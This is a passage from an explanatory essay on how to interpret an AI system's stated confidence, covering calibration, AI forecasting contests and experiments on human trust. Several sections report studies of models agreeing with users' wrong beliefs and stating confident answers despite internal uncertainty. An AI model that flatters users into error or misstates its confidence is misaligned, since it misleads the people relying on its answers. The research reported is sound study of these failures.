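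Less extreme probabilities aren't necessarily better. Jhang also added a sentence that made the statement more likely or less likely, and measured how far the probability moved in the right direction. For OLMo 2, the average movement was 20 percentage points with one estimate and 6 with five. For GPT-6.1 Sol, it was 25 with one and 23 with five. Since nobody knows the correct probabilities for these scenes, the experiment can't show which way of asking gives better calibration, but it does show that a record compiled with one form of question may not apply to another.

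The wording of the evidence also had an effect. When Jhang introduced the added sentence with "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned", GPT-6.1 Sol's probability moved by 20 points instead of 25. A smaller shift is reasonable for hearsay, but the probability also moved in the wrong direction slightly more often, which hearsay wouldn't explain. If the ferry user writes that a neighbour told her about the winter timetable, she may get a different percentage than if she states it as fact.

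### A user who gives her own view first

Her own opinion can affect the answer even more. Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then told it that a second, fictitious model had chosen the same latitude or the other one, and how often that model was right. They measured Gemma's confidence by corrected token probabilities and compared each change in confidence with the change Bayes' theorem required.

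Suppose the model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The model's odds should fall from 4 to 12/7, a probability of 0.63. On average, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, a shift that large would lower the model's confidence to 0.37, and it would change its answer. Agreement moved Gemma's confidence only 1.10 times as far as it should have.

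An adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question gives no information. When such an adviser disagreed with Gemma, Gemma still usually changed its answer unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77.

Those figures come from trials in which the model couldn't see its first answer. In a chat, that answer stays in view, and seeing it raised Gemma's confidence by about 0.21 even though it provided no new information. After allowing for this, Kumaran and colleagues found that opposing advice still moved Gemma's confidence 2.0 times as far as it should have.

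Users often tell a chatbot that its answer is wrong and propose another at the same time. Tran tested the two separately on small open models and found that the proposed answer had most of the effect, whether it was right or wrong. Saying only "I think that's wrong" made answers unstable but rarely corrected a mistake. Of 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had already answered wrongly twice, asking again corrected two, and starting a new chat corrected none. Supplying the right answer corrected between 75% and 95%. A user who doesn't know the answer therefore gains little by asking "are you sure?", and if a user suggests an answer, the model is likely to repeat it.

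*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models agreed with a user's wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average after statements such as "I believe the answer is X". The rate ranged from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families, and today's chatbots may behave differently. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined cases in which a model answered correctly on its own but wrongly after the user stated a mistaken opinion. The same internal components carried the opinion however the user phrased it, while pushback that proposed no answer worked through a different mechanism.

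A calculation with invented numbers shows how this affects the ferry user. She thinks it 60% likely that the ferry doesn't run on winter Sundays. If she asks without giving her view, the chatbot is right 80% of the time, whether the ferry runs or not. If she first writes "I don't think it runs", the chatbot switches to her answer in 60% of the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed. It then answers "no" with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92 if the ferry doesn't run, and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68 if it does. The likelihood ratio for "no" is only 1.35, compared with 4 if she hadn't given her view.

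| Chatbot's answer | Her credence in "no ferry" if she only asks | Her credence if she states her view first |
|---|---|---|
| "No" (agrees with her) | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| "Yes" (disagrees) | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Once she has stated her view, the chatbot's agreement is almost no evidence that she is right, as with the second chatbot that mostly repeated the first. Its disagreement is still just as strong evidence, but it will disagree less often. If she moves to 0.86 when it agrees, she counts her own opinion twice.

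She may not be able to tell from the stated percentage that something is wrong. When users talked Qwen2.5-7B out of a correct answer, its P(True) fell by 0.85 on average, so the model retained some sign of the problem. But users don't see P(True), and in Tran's conversations the stated confidence depended mainly on how long the conversation had lasted. She would do better to ask the question in a new chat before giving her own opinion.

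### Whether confidence guides what the model does

A person's confidence affects whether she answers a question at all, as well as the number she gives when asked how confident she is. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same is true of language models, using GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model.

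The researchers first gave each model 1,000 four-option factual questions with no chance to abstain. They measured its confidence in two ways, from corrected token probabilities and from what it stated after answering. When they asked the same questions again with a fifth option for abstaining, the models abstained mostly on those where their confidence had been low. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect on abstention as the other factors the researchers considered, such as the topic of the question.

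This correlation might have had some other cause, so the researchers intervened on Gemma. They averaged its internal activity over 25 high-confidence answers, subtracted the average for 25 low-confidence ones, and added the difference to its activity on other questions. Gemma then abstained less often, and it abstained more often when they subtracted the difference instead. In a last test, models told to abstain below a given confidence level adjusted their behavior to that level.

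The stated confidence helped predict when a model would abstain, even after controlling for the token probabilities, but it was worse than the token probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both measures capture only part of the information inside the model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this. It found that models contain well-calibrated information about their accuracy, but that the pattern encoding it barely overlaps with the pattern behind stated confidence. A method that read the first pattern and steered the stated number to match it made calibration four to seven times better.

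So a model can have better information about its own accuracy than it gives the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. That description makes sense only if the model's uncertainty can show up somewhere other than its stated confidence.

A refusal to answer isn't a precise signal of error either. When Tran gave Qwen2.5-7B the option to abstain, it abstained on 94% of the questions it kept getting wrong, but also on 62% of those it kept getting right. It was therefore only about 1.5 times as likely to abstain on the first group as on the second.

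### Whether there is a credence to report

If a model's confidence guides its behavior, perhaps the model has a credence, and the stated number is an attempt to report it. In *On the Attribution of Confidence to Large Language Models*, Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street (2024) argue that scientists who attribute credences to models should be taken literally, as making claims that are true or false. They think it plausible that models have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. But they doubt that the usual experiments measure credences correctly, so many particular attributions could be false even if models have credences.

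The experiments on abstaining strengthen the case that models have credences, because they show that something inside a model varies with its chance of being right and affects whether it answers. The support is limited, because people use credences for much more than deciding whether to answer a quiz question. For example, a person with a credence of 0.8 that the ferry will run uses it to plan her weekend and revises it when she hears about a storm.

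Tran's results suggest otherwise. They show that at least one of the two measures is badly distorted, and they leave open whether there is a single underlying confidence at all. He argues that the measures can't both be estimates of one underlying confidence if they respond to different things the user does and disagree about the same conversation. That conclusion is too strong, because two faulty thermometers can disagree about one temperature, and one of them may drift for reasons unrelated to it.

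Another objection, made in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), is that a model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that stated confidence may be learned rhetoric. People's percentages also reflect more than their credence. Ulmer and colleagues describe how speakers round their numbers, hedge to be polite, and overstate their confidence to persuade.

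The ferry user could judge how far to rely on the figure by tallying how often the chatbot's "80% confident" answers to questions like hers were right. This works whether the figure came from imitation or from a real credence.

### Testimony or an instrument's reading

Philosophers have asked a similar question about flat statements from machines. Ori Freiman (*AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, 2024) explains that most theories deny that a chatbot can testify because they assume that it has no intentions, that nobody can hold it to the norms that govern speakers, and that it isn't a proper object of trust. Freiman thinks philosophers built these theories around human speakers, and proposes a separate category of "AI-testimony" for what chatbots produce.

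The alternative is to treat "80% confident" like the reading on a gauge. You rely on a gauge because someone has compared its readings with the true values under conditions like yours, not because you credit it with good intentions. If you learn that it reads five degrees too high, you subtract five without accusing it of anything.

The two approaches differ most when the user has no record of how often the chatbot's stated probabilities are right. A non-reductionist who counted the chatbot as a testifier might let the ferry user adopt 80% by default. Someone who treated it as a gauge would say that a reading from an unchecked gauge doesn't support any particular probability. The second answer is better here, because a user who has heard how widely calibration varies between models and subjects has a special reason to doubt the 80%. A reductionist's advice is in practice close to the advice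 for a gauge.

Unlike a thermometer reading, however, a chatbot's answer can change when you state your opinion. Its makers can also replace the model without changing the interface. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* limits its conclusions to the model versions it tested, because updates may alter calibration. A useful record of a chatbot's calibration therefore has to specify the version, the kind of question, how the chatbot was asked for its confidence, and what the user had said beforehand.

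Unlike a thermometer, a chatbot can also give reasons. If it replies that the operator's winter timetable lists a 10:15 boat on Sundays, the user can look that up. Her belief then rests on the timetable, whether or not the chatbot counts as a testifier. The percentage gives her nothing similar to look up. But if a company publishes a calibration record for its chatbot, people are vouching for that record, and she can ask whether they are honest and competent. Their testimony can therefore support her use of the percentage even if the chatbot's output isn't testimony.

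### Converting "85%" into a probability

Suppose Claude Fable 5 answers a question about a set of documents and says it is 85% confident. Sánchez's results give a rough reliability curve for such questions. The table combines his two versions of the test and leaves out four answers without a stated confidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 7 | 2 | 29% |
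| 60–79% | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| 80–89% | 46 | 30 | 65% |
| 90–100% | 178 | 164 | 92% |

About 65% of the answers in the confidence band that contains 85% were right. A listener who started with almost no opinion, Beta(1, 1), would now put the chance that such an answer is right at 31/48, or 0.65. One who had expected 80% of such answers to be right, and gave that expectation the weight of ten earlier reports, would put it at 38/56, or 0.68. The two estimates are close and both are below 75%, so either listener should check the documents first if she would act only on a probability above 75%.

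The curve is crude. The 46 answers come from at most 41 different questions, some asked several times, so they provide less evidence than 46 independent answers would. The odd 90% figure for the 60–79% band comes from ten answers. The grader also rejected some correct answers, so the true frequency for the 80–89% band may be somewhat higher than 65%.

Suppose a mathematician asks ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra about an open conjecture, and the model states an 85% chance of settling it. In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, the model solved 3 of the 8 problems in this band. The listener who started with almost no opinion would now estimate the chance at 0.40, and the one who expected 80% would estimate it at 0.61. The second estimate is hard to defend, because the model solved only 6 of the other 79 problems and was overconfident at almost every level. But the record doesn't determine a better estimate.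 Several of the solved problems shared a method, and if the mathematician picked the conjecture herself, the model's tendency to choose problems it had overrated may not affect this case. She can conclude that the chance is well below 85%, and that this problem is a better prospect than one the model put at 55%.

On document questions, only 5 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 246 stated confidence figures were below 90%, so there is almost no data on how often it is right when it says 85%. For Fable 5 on the question about the seventeen-year-old, a curve of accuracy against stated confidence would be nearly flat. Whatever confidence it stated, the best estimate of its chance of being right would be close to its overall accuracy on that task.

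The ferry question doesn't belong to any of these sets. If Fable 5 read the operator's timetable before answering, the document curve is the nearest match, and about 0.65 is a reasonable starting point for an answer marked "80% confident". If it answered from memory, that curve doesn't apply. The user can ask for the timetable to find out which it did, and she will hardly need the percentage once she has it.

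## AI forecasters scored on public questions

The ferry user would have to compile her own record of her chatbot's answers about timetables. For public events, several websites already keep such records. They collect probabilities from AI systems before an election or a central bank meeting, and publish the systems' scores afterwards. Suppose one of these systems gives an 80% chance that the central bank will cut interest rates next month.

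An AI forecaster is usually a language model inside a program that gathers information for it. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten copies of a model search the news separately, and each gives a probability. A supervising model looks for points where they disagree, runs more searches to settle them, and revises the average if it is confident that it should. A formula then adjusts the result. On one set of 498 questions, single forecasts had a Brier score of 0.118, the average of ten scored 0.114, and the full system scored 0.108.

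### How a contest rewards honest probabilities

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a seasonal contest for AI forecasters, or bots. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. The bots had an hour and a half to answer each question. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chose for their past records, answered 99 of the same questions and had three days for each. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

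The bots and the professionals need to answer the same questions because a score means little unless we know how hard the questions were. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise.

The contest also needs a scoring rule that makes honesty pay. Suppose a bot's best estimate of the chance of a rate cut is 80%. If it states 80%, its squared error will be 0.04 if the bank cuts rates and 0.64 if it doesn't, so its expected Brier score is

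0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16

The table compares this with other figures the bot might state, and with two other rules. One penalises the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The other, which Metaculus bases its scores on, gives 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability the bot assigned to what happened.

| Stated chance | Expected distance (lower is better) | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected logarithmic score (higher is better) |
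|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.44 | 0.20 | −59 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 0.16 | −50 |
| 95% | 0.23 | 0.18 | −64 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 | minus infinity |

If the contest scored forecasts by their plain distance from the outcome, the bot would do best by claiming to be certain. Under a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier or logarithmic rule, a forecaster expects her best score from stating her actual estimate. Such rules give a bot's developer a reason to make it report its best estimate, though that estimate may still be poor. Prizes for the top places weaken this incentive somewhat, since a bot that is behind may have a better chance of winning a prize if it reports extreme probabilities.

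### The bots' results in 2026

Metaculus compares the bots with the professionals by forming a team from the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals didn't answer. On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability for what happened to the professionals' probability, so a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) gives the average scores for every season in which the two teams have competed.

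| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that where the professionals gave 70% to what happened, the bots gave about 57%. With a score of −0.26, the bots would have given 69.8%. The summer difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), but that doesn't prove the teams are equal, because the data are also compatible with a true gap of about six points in either direction.

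The best bots, as a team, nearly tied with the professionals. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. A listener therefore can't assume that a forecaster is as good as the team of best bots just because it is an AI.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. AFP (2026) reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that bots took the top two places in September 2026, the first win for an AI. In August, de Neufville (2026) had noted in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places. Although he works with an AI forecasting company, he compared such results to exhibition matches and thought they didn't show that bots were as good as human forecasters. The team comparison is better evidence, because leading a long list of individuals takes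 some luck as well as skill.

### What a bot's 80% means

A listener can't learn from a ranking how often a bot's 80% forecasts come true. Metaculus's spring report gives the bots' scores but no calibration curves, and forecasters with different calibration can have the same score. A forecaster who says 80% and is right 80% of the time has a Brier score of 0.16, the same as one who says 60% about events that always happen.

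Alur and colleagues found a milder form of this second fault. They report that language models hedge, and may give 60% when the true chance is about 85%. Their formula corrects this by raising the odds to the power √3 (about 1.73), which turns a forecast of 60% into 67% and one of 80% into 92%. If the uncorrected model gives 80%, a listener should therefore be more than 80% confident, provided that the pattern holds for her question. If the finished system gives 80%, she shouldn't adjust it upward, because that forecast already includes the correction.

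Other models are overconfident. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) cites a 2025 finding that leading models were systematically overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. In *How the five AIs actually did*, a hobbyist's small test on football matches, GPT-5.5 was the most overconfident of five models, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was underconfident, with an average stated confidence of 45% when it was right 65% of the time. Bot makers surveyed by Metaculus disagreed about whether to correct forecasts afterwards.

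A listener who knows little about interest rates and hears 80% from a highly ranked bot can still reasonably adopt 80% as her own probability. Roussos's defence of copying applies because the listener doesn't know which way the bot errs. If her decision depends on whether the chance is nearer 70% or 80%, she needs that bot's own calibration curve. A season of 297 questions is unlikely to provide one, since it would take about 200 forecasts of 80% to tell the two apart.

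### The AI's number, the market's and the crowd's

She may also be able to look up a market price. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains how a price can be read as a probability. A price of 60 cents for a share that pays 100 cents if the bank cuts rates, and nothing otherwise, implies a 60% chance of a cut. Traders who think the chance is higher have a reason to buy, which pushes the price up.

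Market prices and crowd forecasts have much longer records than any bot. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. On Metaculus, a median of all users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones has ranked in the top ten over every two-year period since 2016.

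Few AI systems have improved on a market price they were shown. ForecastBench, a public test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, includes questions from prediction platforms and gives forecasters the price from ten days before their forecasts are due. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The superforecasters had answered different questions in 2024, so the comparison relied on a statistical adjustment.

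*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the same data, compared 527 forecasters with the market instead. After allowing for the number of comparisons, 442 did significantly worse than the market price and none did significantly better. This standard is demanding because it uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was more accurate than the older price in the prompt. But 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries also did no better than repeating the older price would have. Without the price, the institute's baseline models scored 51.5 on its index, barely more than the 50 they would have scored by always forecasting 50%. With the price, they scored 68.1, but copying it would have scored 70.9.

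If an AI has seen a market price of 60% and says 80%, its forecast may already reflect the price. Averaging the two would then count the price twice. For most of the systems in Dominus's analysis, the listener would do better to use the price alone.

An AI's forecast can still add something to a market price. Alur and colleagues tested their system on 1,610 questions drawn from 322 heavily traded markets. The system had a Brier score of 0.126 and the market 0.111, but a weighted average of the two scored 0.106. The best weights were about one third for the AI and two thirds for the market. If the AI says 80% and the market 60%, a listener using these weights would arrive at

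0.33 × 0.80 + 0.67 × 0.60 = 0.67

Multiplying the odds, as Upco does, would give 0.86. Alur and colleagues tested only weighted averages, so their results don't show which rule is more accurate. But an AI and a market that follow the same news are unlikely to have the separate evidence that Upco requires. The weights also don't suit every set of questions. On 76 easier questions, the system scored 0.085 without seeing the market price and 0.075 after seeing it, compared with 0.097 for the market. Averaging the 0.075 forecasts with the price, which the system had already taken into account, made the score slightly worse, at 0.079.

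The two numbers should also date from the same day. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) warns against comparing the forecast of a model that has no information from after its training date with a market's closing price, which reflects news up to the close. For the same reason, a listener shouldn't average last week's AI forecast with today's price if the central bank has made an announcement in between.

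### Questions and versions without a record

An AI forecaster is most useful where there is no market or crowd to consult, but its record is also less likely to apply there. Contest questions have written criteria for deciding the answer, but Metaculus still had to annul 30 of the 327 it asked in spring 2026. If a user asks whether a rate cut will "work" and the AI answers 80%, no outcome would show whether that was a good forecast. She could instead ask whether unemployment will be below 5% in a year.

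A user's question can be clear and still differ from the questions in an AI's record. About two thirds of the yes-or-no questions in the spring contest resolved "no", but a user's own questions may resolve "no" at a different rate. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) found that prediction markets about whether people would achieve their own goals had an average final price of 49.4%, although only 45.0% resolved "yes". These prices also distinguished less well between events that happened and events that didn't, with a resolution score of 0.146 compared with 0.195 for outside events. The study concerns markets, but it gives someone who asks an AI whether she will finish her thesis by June a reason not to rely on its record on elections.

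*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) discusses conditional questions, such as how likely a recession is if the central bank cuts rates. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Causal questions, such as whether the cut would cause a recession, are harder still. Recessions may be more common after rate cuts because central banks cut rates when the economy is already weakening, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the cut. The institute is therefore testing AI systems on *Freeciv*, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved position with one thing changed.

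Alexander also reports that forecasters do unusually badly on AI progress. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems that year. AI has since solved one of these famous mathematics problems. A single surprise proves little, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but he says forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year.

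A different set-up can also change a model's record. Metaculus ran GPT-5.1 twice with the same prompt and news source. It averaged 11.3 points against the other test bots with more reasoning and 4.6 with less. All eight models Metaculus tested this way did better with more reasoning. Outside developers may also change their bots during a season, so one bot's score can combine results from several versions.

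A listener also can't assume that a newer version of a model forecasts at least as well as an older one. Li and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 (both old models by late 2026) the same questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no access to news. On about 1,500 recent questions, the newer model's Brier score was worse by 0.009, a small but statistically significant difference. On the 34 about geopolitics, the older model scored 0.102 and the newer one 0.229, not much better than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. With so few questions, some of that gap may be due to chance.

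### When the news changes

The main contests show little about how well AI systems update their forecasts. Metaculus (2026) doesn't require bots to update in its seasonal contest, though it does in a smaller one called Market Pulse.

In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) gave six small open models questions from Metaculus, first alone and then with a relevant news item, and compared the change in each model's stated confidence with the change in the human crowd's forecast. The models' revisions were generally too small, and their direction matched the crowd's in only 22% to 35% of cases. The method may explain part of this, because the models answered on a ten-point scale and so couldn't make the small changes the crowd could. When the researchers asked only whether the forecast should go up, go down or stay the same, the best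 model matched the crowd 49% of the time. Giving the models all the news since the question opened, rather than just the latest item, didn't help. These models are far weaker than those behind the leading bots, so the figures don't apply to current systems.

Larger systems benefit from current news when they make a new forecast. Alur and colleagues tested their system on 64 markets that were still open. It had a Brier score of 0.100 when it could search for news and 0.361 when it couldn't, which is worse than always saying 50%. After an important announcement, a listener should therefore ask for a new forecast and check that the system has searched for the news.

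A forecast can also change too readily. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, from a firm that sells human forecasts, criticises AI systems that rely on market prices to predict the Federal Reserve's decisions. It describes a case in which superforecasters barely changed their forecasts because the Fed had signalled nothing, and they turned out to be right. It argues that an AI tied to market prices would have to change its forecast when they moved. If an AI's stated chance of a rate cut jumps from 60% to 80% overnight, the listener should ask whether the AI found news about the Fed or only saw the price change.

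## Two experiments on people shown an AI's confidence

A listener with a good enough record of an AI's past accuracy can correct its stated probabilities by arithmetic. Few people do this when they use a chatbot, so it matters how they respond to an AI's confidence without that correction. Mark Steyvers, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, has worked on two experiments on this question. In one, people read an AI's explanations and judged how likely its answers were to be right. In the other, they saw the AI's confidence as a percentage and could learn from experience how reliable it was.

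### Judging an answer by its explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared language models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions in a few words. All three models were old by late 2026. The researchers measured each model's confidence by its token probabilities, using the P(True) method for the trivia questions.

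Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, but never its confidence, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Of these, 122 read the models' default explanations. The other 179 read explanations that the researchers had prompted the models to write in three lengths, beginning with a phrase such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure".

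Steyvers and colleagues looked for two gaps between a model's confidence in its answers and people's confidence in them. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely the two kinds of confidence match the model's accuracy. They measured this by the average distance between confidence and accuracy, where a smaller distance means better calibration. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well the two kinds of confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. They measured this by the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

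| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Calibration error, people reading default explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error, people reading matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Discrimination, model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Discrimination, people reading default explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Discrimination, people reading matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

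People who read the default explanations were only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The models' token probabilities separated them much better, but the explanations didn't include that information.

The calibration gap is harder to interpret. The researchers chose questions so that the model's confidence covered the whole range, which gave them more hard questions than a random sample would. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but on only 63% of those in the experiment. A participant who expected its usual accuracy would look overconfident for the reason Dorst gives, that the test was harder than she could have known. But this can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which was right on 51% of the full set of questions and 50% of the selected ones. The objection also doesn't apply to the discrimination gap, since someone who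 expects too much of every answer can still notice that some are more doubtful than others.

People became more confident in GPT-3.5's answers with each increase in the length of its explanations. The long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the barest versions gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. Discrimination was no better with the long explanations (0.54) than with the barest versions (0.57). The researchers varied the length regardless of whether the answer was right, so length shouldn't have changed a reader's credence.

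### Wording that matches the model's confidence

In that comparison, the phrases "sure" and "not sure" had no connection with the model's real confidence. Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the phrases matched it, using only the existing judgments where the wording happened to fit. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" when its confidence was at most 65%, "sure" when it was above 75%, and "somewhat sure" in between. Both gaps narrowed for all three models, as the table shows.

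The researchers chose these cut-off points because they gave the best results on the same data, which makes the method look better than it is. But with GPT-3.5, calibration error averaged 0.20 and discrimination averaged 0.65 across all the cut-off points they tried, still better than with the default explanations. So the improvement doesn't depend on choosing the best cut-off points. However, no participant read a whole series of matched explanations.

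The matched wording didn't help people answer the questions. Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also gave their own answers after seeing the model's. With GPT-3.5, they were right 51% of the time, compared with 52% for the model. When people disagreed with a model's answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Knowing better which answers are doubtful helps only if someone has another way to find out, as the ferry user does.

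ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that larger models and more reasoning generally improved the calibration of stated confidence, although newer models weren't always better. But users still have to judge the explanations they read. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 people with a high-school education problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong, and most participants couldn't solve the problems themselves.

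| What people saw with the answer | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted | Judgments that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| An argument for it | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60% |

An argument for the answer made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Arguments on both sides were the only addition that clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers. But people who saw the full reasoning made just as many correct judgments as people who saw both sides, so Palod and colleagues go too far when they conclude that only two-sided explanations really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. With 25 people in each group, some of the differences may also be due to chance.

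### What "unlikely" means to a model and to a person

Matching words to confidence works only if the reader and the model use the words for the same probabilities. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give each of eleven expressions a probability from 0 to 100. They compared the answers with averages that Mosteller and Youtz had compiled from 20 studies of people, well before chatbots existed.

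The models ranked the words in the same order as people did and gave almost the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The average of 37 combines very different answers, since some people take "possible" to mean nearly zero and others about 50.

Models also assigned higher probabilities than people to words such as "unlikely" and "likely". People's averages for these two words add up to 85 and the models' to about 96, a difference of about five points per word. The difference seemed slightly larger for negative words, but the evidence was weak. If a model writes that the ferry is "unlikely" to run on Sundays, a reader may therefore infer a lower probability than the model assigns to the word.

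This assumes that a model uses and interprets a word in the same way. Petridis and colleagues tested this by giving each model a number, asking for a word to describe it, and then asking separately what number the word meant. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 27.7 for Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Llama could have reduced its average error to 25 by answering "50" every time. With the best models, putting the number into words loses little information, but a percentage avoids the translation, so the reader only needs to know how often answers with that percentage are right.

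### Fifty rounds with a misleading percentage

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can learn this from experience. Two hundred people each completed 50 rounds in about nine minutes. In each round, they watched coloured dots move for one second. An AI then named the colour with the most dots and gave its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. The participant judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. There were equal numbers of each colour, so only the AI's confidence could help participants judge its answer.

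The researchers assigned each participant to one of four versions of the AI, which were all right half the time but differed in their stated confidence. They drew the confidence figures from two overlapping distributions, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. In the standard version, confidence was usually around 73% for right answers and 27% for wrong ones. The overconfident version had higher figures for both, at around 88% and 50%, and the underconfident version had lower ones. In the reversed version, wrong answers had the higher figures. The table below, calculated from these distributions, shows how often the AI was right at each level of stated confidence.

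| Stated confidence | Standard | Overconfident | Underconfident | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 100% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 74% | 100% |
| 40% | 4% | 0% | 99% | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 60% | 96% | 1% | 100% | 4% |
| 70% | 100% | 26% | 100% | 0% |
| 80% | 100% | 95% | 100% | 0% |

Even the standard AI wasn't calibrated in the sense used for weather forecasts, since 96% of the answers it gave with 60% confidence were right. It was well scaled only in that 50% was the right place to switch from rejecting its answers to accepting them. The overconfident AI also differed from Cal, the forecaster whose 90% predictions came true 80% of the time. The overconfident AI's users had to find a sharp boundary between 70% and 80% confidence, below which it was usually wrong and above which it was nearly always right.

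An ideal observer who knew the distributions could judge with 97% accuracy whether the AI was right. The next table compares participants' accuracy with that of someone who took the AI's stated confidence at face value, calling the AI right if the figure was above 50%, wrong if it was below 50%, and guessing if it was exactly 50%.

| Version of the AI | First ten rounds | Last ten rounds | Taking the figures at face value |
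|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% | 97% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% | 75% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% | 75% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% | 3% |

Participants improved with every version. With the overconfident and underconfident AIs, they ended well above the 75% they would have scored by taking the percentages at face value, so they had learned to correct them. More surprisingly, users of the standard AI began at 62%, even though its percentages needed no correction. They relied on the percentages too little at first, perhaps because they trusted their own impressions of the dots, which were worthless. Part of the improvement with every version may therefore have come from learning to use the AI's confidence at all.

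The reversed AI was much harder to learn. Li and Steyvers counted participants as having failed to learn if they were right in 60% or fewer of the last 20 rounds. With the reversed AI, 44% of participants failed, compared with fewer than 15% with each of the other AIs.

### Baseline trust and sensitivity to confidence

To describe what participants learned, Li and Steyvers used a linear-in-log-odds model. Let c be the confidence that the AI states and v the probability that the participant gives to its being right. The model assumes that

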